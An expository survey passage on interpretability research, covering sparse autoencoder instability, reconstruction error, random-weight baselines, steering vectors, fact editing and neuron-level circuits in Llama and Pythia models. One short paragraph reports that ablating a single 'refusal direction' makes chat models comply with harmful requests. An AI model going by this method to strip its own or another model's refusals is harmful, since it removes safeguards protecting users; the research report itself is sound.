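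The units a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched units between the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 units each had 42% of their units in common. For Llama 3 8B, two with about 131,000 units each had 30% in common. Across nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the units in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

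These numbers depend on the type of autoencoder. Most of the dictionaries used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The older design with ReLU and an L1 penalty was more stable, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of that kind found that more than 90% of units were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Some unshared units had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained with another seed would not have found that unit.

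Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less alarming account of the same instability. Across several models, layers and types of autoencoder, they estimated how likely each unit was to reappear when training was repeated with a new random seed. The stable units carried most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Most unstable units responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually.

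Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units lie in subspaces that reappear across seeds. For example, suppose one dictionary has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a dictionary trained from another seed has the same three rotated by 60 degrees within the plane. No direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, so the count of shared units is zero, even though both dictionaries span the same plane. Much of the difference between seeds may therefore be in how the dictionaries divide a region of activation space, rather than in which regions they represent.

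### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually choose dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations, assuming that a sparse and accurate reconstruction must use roughly the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) repeated Sharkey and colleagues' 2022 test on artificial data under harder conditions. It used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, whereas the 2022 test used only twice as many directions as dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

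The test may be too hard. With k active features in m dimensions, interference on a feature is typically about √(k/m), which is 0.45 for the test's 20 active features in 100 dimensions. The real dictionaries Korznikov and colleagues trained had 160 active units in a 2,304-dimensional stream, which would give about 0.26. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the features were recoverable in that setting. Another method in the same setting explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 features, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary is right.

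The part that autoencoders fail to reconstruct has a structure of its own. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector

e = h − ĥ

for dictionaries of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map that predicted e from h, and it explained about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72%. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of h explaining 70 to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Large dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones.

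If a dictionary leaves out whole features, its error should be linearly predictable, because each missing feature is a linear part of h, and adding units should reduce that error. Adding units did reduce the error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at fixed sparsity, even as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this nonlinear part, which reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable units. It still raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest.

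One possible cause of the nonlinear error is the encoder, which has to estimate all the strengths in a single pass. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best strengths, but the error fell only slightly. This is the first result here that counts against the equation as well as the autoencoder. If sparse sums of directions described everything in h, a larger dictionary and a better search should have removed more of the error. The experiment doesn't show what the remaining error contains.

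### Interpretable units from random weights

An interpretability method should find less meaning in an untrained network than in a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model with versions that had random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared.

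A language model described each unit and then judged whether marked tokens in new text fitted the description. Scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, particularly in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models the random versions scored lower, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer.

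The likely explanation is that text already has the structure the autoencoder looks for. Suppose the embeddings are sparse sums x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds a few nonzero strengths. Multiplying by any matrix W, even a random one, gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. A random network that preserves this structure will still give the autoencoder something to find, namely the tokens.

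Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the unit's activation that falls on token t. H is zero for a unit that responds to one token only. In trained models it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed lower and did not rise. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models. Their objection is to the average scores, which treat a detector for a single word and a detector for an idea as equally good.

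The result also weakens one argument for superposition. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random MLP looked sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. So the success of a sparse dictionary can't show that a network learned to pack in extra features during training.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In their main comparison, they kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing facts in the model (0.73 compared with 0.72).

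A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows more learning than it may seem to, because it leaves a perpendicular component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance with one type of autoencoder, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. With another type, their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But in a test that used the single best unit to classify texts, frozen and trained directions both reached 0.70 at one level of sparsity. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on autoencoders.

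### Comparisons with simple baselines

Researchers can test whether autoencoders help with a practical task, such as probing, without knowing the true features. An ordinary linear probe learns a weight for every coordinate, while a probe on an autoencoder's units uses only a few of them. If the units match real concepts, this should help when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder units with other methods on 113 datasets with too few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results when the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. In a summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,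 the same group described these results as substantially more negative than its earlier ones and warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. To find out whether autoencoders were worth further work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team deprioritized fundamental research on autoencoders for the time being. The decision mattered because DeepMind had published Gemma Scope, the large public set of autoencoders that Chanin, Engels and their colleagues used.

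The evidence on steering is more divided. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways to make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on concepts from several Stack Exchange forums, using AxBench's own ratings. The 2025 ranking therefore seems to depend on how researchers select and apply the units. For circuits, the ordinary MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used are another simple baseline.

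The main defence of autoencoders is that these comparisons test the wrong ability. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and may find a property that nobody had thought of. In the banana example, features led Kamath and colleagues to a mechanism they had not expected, which a probe for the expected mechanism would not have suggested.

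This defence is reasonable, and Kantamneni and colleagues say that their results do not rule out usefulness on other tasks. But they also tried tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and poor labels in a dataset. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Defending autoencoders as discovery tools therefore requires comparing them with other discovery methods, which researchers have done less often than they have compared probes.

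### Circles and curves

Some features do not fit on a line. Earlier in 2024, Engels, Liao and other colleagues had described circular representations of weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. If the days are numbered k = 0 to 6, each has a position on a circle in a two-dimensional plane:

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Adding three days means turning by three sevenths of a circle, so Saturday plus three days gives Tuesday without a separate rule for the end of the week.

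A single direction can't identify the day of the week. The projection onto the Monday direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a second coordinate is needed to distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The two coordinates aren't separate features either, because each nearly determines the other. Engels and his colleagues called a feature like this irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

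"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used autoencoders to find circular features. It grouped autoencoder units with similar directions and examined the shape of what each group reconstructed. One group in GPT-2 formed a circle of weekdays. In Mistral and Llama models, it then changed the position on the circle while the model worked out questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This changed the model's answers, so the circle is part of the computation.

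In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more elaborate case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it must keep track of how many characters are in the current line to predict where the line will break. It represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions, so that nearby counts have similar vectors and distant counts have quite different ones. A single direction would make it hard to distinguish 50 characters from 51, while a perpendicular direction for every count would take too many dimensions.

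Certain attention heads compare the count with the line width. Their QK circuits rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full. An autoencoder describes the count curve with a series of units, each active over a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. A graph made of these units isn't wrong, but it splits one quantity into many pieces and hides the rotation.

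### Amending the equation

The theory can include such features if it lets each one occupy a small subspace instead of a line:

h ≈ b + D₁c₁ + D₂c₂ + … + Dₙcₙ

Here Dᵢ is a matrix with a few columns and cᵢ is a short vector that gives the position within the subspace. Most of the cᵢ are zero for any one input. If every Dᵢ has a single column, this is the original equation. Superposition is still possible, but it now means the features together need more dimensions than the layer has.

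Counting dictionary units can greatly overstate how much a model has packed into a layer, even if superposition is real. A dictionary might use seven units for the days of the week, and seven directions in a plane look like superposition. Treated as a circle, though, the days are one feature that needs exactly two dimensions.

The amendment might also explain part of the instability between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggested that different seeds may divide the same nonlinear feature into different sets of directions. If so, we would expect reproducible subspaces, which Gerasimov and colleagues found. But most of their unstable units respond to rare surface forms, which do not look like pieces of a circle, so the connection is still a guess.

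Other representations do not fit even the amended equation. Engels and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others, which found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains in recurrent networks trained on artificial data. In 2024 Lewis Smith argued that the evidence supports only a weak form of the theory, in which some features are linear and others may not be. This weak form is compatible with every result described here, but under it a perfect dictionary of directions could still leave out part of what the model represents. It therefore does not guarantee the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped to use to rule out harmful behaviour.

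## Progress without superposition theory, and the return to neurons, 2022 to 2026

Several advances since 2022 did not use superposition theory, and they are the hardest test of the claim that progress depended on it. Some researchers edited facts in a language model or steered its behaviour without interpreting any neurons or training a dictionary. Others returned to studying neurons and found them more useful than most of the field had assumed.

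### Locating and editing facts

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, looks up a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
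2. They run the same text again but add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one token position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the prediction depends on.

Repeating the third step across the whole model pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then treated such a layer as a memory they could rewrite. Let k be the vector of all its neurons' activations and W the matrix of their output weights, so that the layer writes W·k. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they recorded the activations k* for "Eiffel Tower", searched for an output v* that led the model to say "Rome", and changed W so that it turned k* into v*. The smallest change that does this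 is

W′ = W + (v* − W·k*)·k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ·k*)

For another subject with activations k, the output shifts in proportion to k*ᵀ·k, so a subject whose activations are perpendicular to k* keeps its old output. The published method, ROME, also corrects for how activations usually vary, which reduces the effect on other subjects.

The edit uses the activations as a whole, so it doesn't require knowing what any neuron means. Its success is weaker evidence of where the model had stored the fact. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that causal tracing hardly predicted which layer was best to edit.

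Restoring saved activations, now usually called activation patching, is older than the theory of superposition. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, attribute its first use on neural networks to two groups in 2020. Wang and colleagues used a variant of it, path patching, on GPT-2 small.

### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers had been training probes on language models since 2016. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early papers found that lower layers encode local properties of a text, but probing soon attracted criticism. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and sparse autoencoders later had the same problem. A probe can also detect a property that the model never uses.

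Steering vectors avoid this last objection because they change what the model does. In a common version, researchers run the model on texts with and without some property and take the difference between the average residual streams:

v = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

They then add a multiple of v to the stream as the model generates text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this approach to study how open chat models refuse harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the stream made the models comply, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea back to arithmetic with word embeddings, which became popular in 2013. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

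Neither method needs more features than dimensions, and one refusal direction fits easily into any residual stream. But both rely on properties being directions. Steering also relies on addition. If a later neuron has input weights w, then after steering it receives

w·(x + αv) = w·x + α·(w·v)

If we ignore layer normalisation, the neuron's total shifts by the same amount whatever the text, and v stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the need for superposition theory than against the residual-stream account.

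This defence of the residual-stream account has limits. Activation patching swaps one vector for another, which would work equally well in a network with no additive stream and no linear features. Work that does use the additive stream does not necessarily depend on the 2021 paper about it, since word-vector arithmetic predates that paper by eight years.

All these methods are also better for controlling a model than for explaining it. Researchers have to choose the property before training a probe or computing a steering vector, and causal tracing shows where information matters but not how the model computes it. The induction-head account, by contrast, describes every step from the repeated token to the prediction.

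### Asking GPT-4 to explain neurons

A more direct alternative to dictionaries was to label all the neurons and accept that many labels would be poor. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score was based mainly on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same scoring method for dictionary directions.

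Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the work that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

A neuron can score low without having several meanings. It may respond to one thing that people have no word for, or GPT-4 may have explained it badly, since human explanations were still better. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe how Bills and colleagues also tested directions other than single neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 explain them, and repeatedly adjusted each direction to raise its score. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718. The high average is not surprising, because the directions were optimised for the test, but it does show that the neuron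 axes were not the easiest to describe.

Explanations that scored highly also had problems. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. When an explanation implied that a neuron should be active, it was right only 64% of the time. Intervening on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they carried the concepts GPT-4 had named. According to project notes reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI later found that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GeLU from the original, so the recorded activations were slightly inaccurate.

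Transluce, a research organisation, improved the procedure in 2024 and applied it to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its researchers trained one model to write descriptions and another to predict activations from them. They generated 20 candidates for each description and kept the one that best predicted the activations. They also described positive and negative activations separately, because Llama neurons can take large values of either sign. The descriptions still cover only when a neuron is active, but circuit researchers could use them as ready-made labels.

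### The wrong vector

Most circuit research had moved to dictionaries, partly because neurons had done badly in comparisons. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, argue that these comparisons used the wrong vector.

An MLP layer with neuron activations h writes m = W_out·h to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of m as the "neurons", but m, like the stream, has no privileged basis. Suppose only one neuron matters for some task, and it has an activation of 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It contributes (1, −1, 1, 1) to m. A circuit made of activations needs one unit for this task, but one made of output coordinates needs four, and in a real model it could need thousands.

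Arora and colleagues measured the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. They scored every unit's contribution to the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs, kept the highest-scoring units, and set the others to their average activations. If D is the logit difference, then

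faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_model − D_none)

where D_none is the difference with every unit averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the other units alone, which should give a score near 0.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. That removed most of the advantage of sparse autoencoders, and a better way of scoring units removed the rest. The usual scoring method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence and averages the gradient along the way. It needs many backward passes (ten in this study) and can be noisy in deep models.

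The replacement, RelP, needs one. If a unit has activation v on one sentence and v′ on its pair, the score is

(v − v′)·∂D/∂v

with the gradient taken through a simplified model. This model freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on the current text, much as an attribution graph does. One correction is necessary because a Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the stream together. If these readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding gives 2·3 + 3·2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at such products.

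When Arora and colleagues ran both tests on the original model with this method, about 200 units gave nearly perfect results. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also much smaller in activations than in outputs, with results close to those of autoencoders.

The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Even with a short list of important neurons, the circuit diagram therefore has far too many connections for a person to read.

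This is the strongest evidence that circuit researchers gave up on neurons too soon, but it does not count against the 2021 account of transformers. Arora and colleagues attribute the hundredfold difference to the activations' privileged basis, a concept for which they cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers who had consistently distinguished activations that have a privileged basis from those that do not would have chosen the right baseline from the start.

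### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had used a cross-layer transcoder. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method returned 257 neurons. Using Transluce's descriptions, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the earlier study, although the model and the units were different.

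They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

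Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost every text, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Automatic grouping helps. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group features or neurons by their descriptions, and it found a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

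Other researchers have found still smaller circuits for agreement. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a single neuron in the small open model Gemma 2B promoted plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative, in both English and Spanish. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduced most of the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head:

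1. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns and strengthen the signal for number.
2. The head copies that signal to the position where the verb must appear. Nearly all of its effect on agreement passes through one direction in its OV circuit.
3. Eight later neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

When they replaced the activations in this circuit with those from the paired sentence, the model's preference moved 83% of the way to the other verb form. The circuit also worked on sentence types they had not used to find it, and on examples from Wikipedia. But they built it partly by hand and left out the first MLP layer, which may compute whether the noun is plural.

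Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may have made neurons sparser, particularly gated layers like Llama's, which multiply two readings of the residual stream. This could mean neurons in the older models really were worse units of analysis. But small neuron circuits also appear in Pythia-1b, which has ordinary GeLU neurons, so they do not depend on gating.

### Few neurons, several meanings

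A sparse circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but not that each of them has only one meaning. The agreement templates contain no base64, song lyrics or Polish surnames, so a neuron that also responds to those things would appear to respond only to grammatical number. Replacing its activation with its average on the templates would give the same result whether or not it had other functions.

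In the addition problems that Arora and colleagues studied, for example, one neuron contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 1, and this pattern alone separates such sums from others nearly perfectly. Yet according to its automatic description, it responds to the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, for sums ending in 7, is described as detecting years such as 2017, which is at least related to its role. The mismatch for the first neuron suggests that either it has two functions or its description is wrong, and the circuit cannot show which.

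*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined the question more systematically, mainly in Gemma 3 4B. In an automated test, neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it drew examples from the whole range. Elhage and colleagues had seen roughly the same pattern in their toy model at intermediate sparsity, so the success of neuron circuits is compatible with superposition.

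Transcoders also separated concepts that individual neurons did not. For the Russian word for "red", the model activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into clearer units. Another test looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

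Many of the features that transcoders reliably learn in later layers closely match single neurons. These features, which read and write along nearly the same directions as a neuron, accounted for more than half of all feature activations in those layers but very few in early layers. They were also the most stable. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared when the researchers retrained it from another random seed, and about half of those matched a neuron.

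Keeping only the strongest neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, once the researchers had trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. The transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

By contrast, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable. Even the neuron that best matched each feature had almost nothing in common with it. Two differences in method partly explain the conflict with the circuit-tracing results. Templeton and colleagues sampled neurons at random, whereas circuit tracing selects the few that matter on a given text, usually when they are strongly active. Their features also came from the residual stream,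 which combines the output of many layers, so they were less likely to match a single neuron than features from a transcoder that imitates one MLP layer.

### Other reasons for the delay

Transformers appeared in 2017, but Olah and his colleagues worked on images until 2021, so much of the delay came before they had tried their methods on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a field in which machine learning mostly meant computer vision. At one leading conference in 2020, papers citing the main vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the main language-processing conferences by more than three to one.

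Language researchers had their own interpretability tradition, and their first workshop on the subject, in 2018, was one of the most popular at its conference. Some linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax or particular strings of tokens, and many confirmed the link by intervening on the neuron. By 2019 they had found components that handled number agreement in LSTMs. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) extended this work to transformers and found that agreement neurons were sparser in models trained to fill in missing words than in those trained to predict the next one.

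Many people were studying language models, but few were trying to reconstruct whole computations from weights, and the two communities hardly read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 the newer community published mainly on blogs and forums, where many language researchers never saw its work, and that it often reinvented existing methods. The boundary between the communities was also arbitrary. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded ROME, even though he credited ROME with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community and have an interest in showing that its work came first, but the dates support their claim.

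Limited access to models explains less. BERT's weights were public from 2018 and GPT-2's from 2019, and researchers used both models for attention studies, the logit lens and early dictionary learning. Access mattered more for larger models, since OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service. Software was a more practical obstacle, because reading and changing a transformer's activations took a lot of custom code. Anthropic had an internal tool for doing this with large models, Garcon, which it called crucial to its research. Outsiders had no comparable tool designed for this work until Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022.

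These causes explain why few people tried, but not why Elhage and colleagues got stuck on MLP layers in 2021 and 2022. They had the staff, models and software, but found a clear meaning for only about a third of the neurons they sampled. They tried to interpret neurons in general, whereas Arora and colleagues first selected the neurons that mattered for a task and then looked up their descriptions. The selection drew on layerwise relevance propagation, a 2015 technique that later researchers had to adapt to transformers. The descriptions came from language models that could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons from examples, which researchers did not have in 2021.
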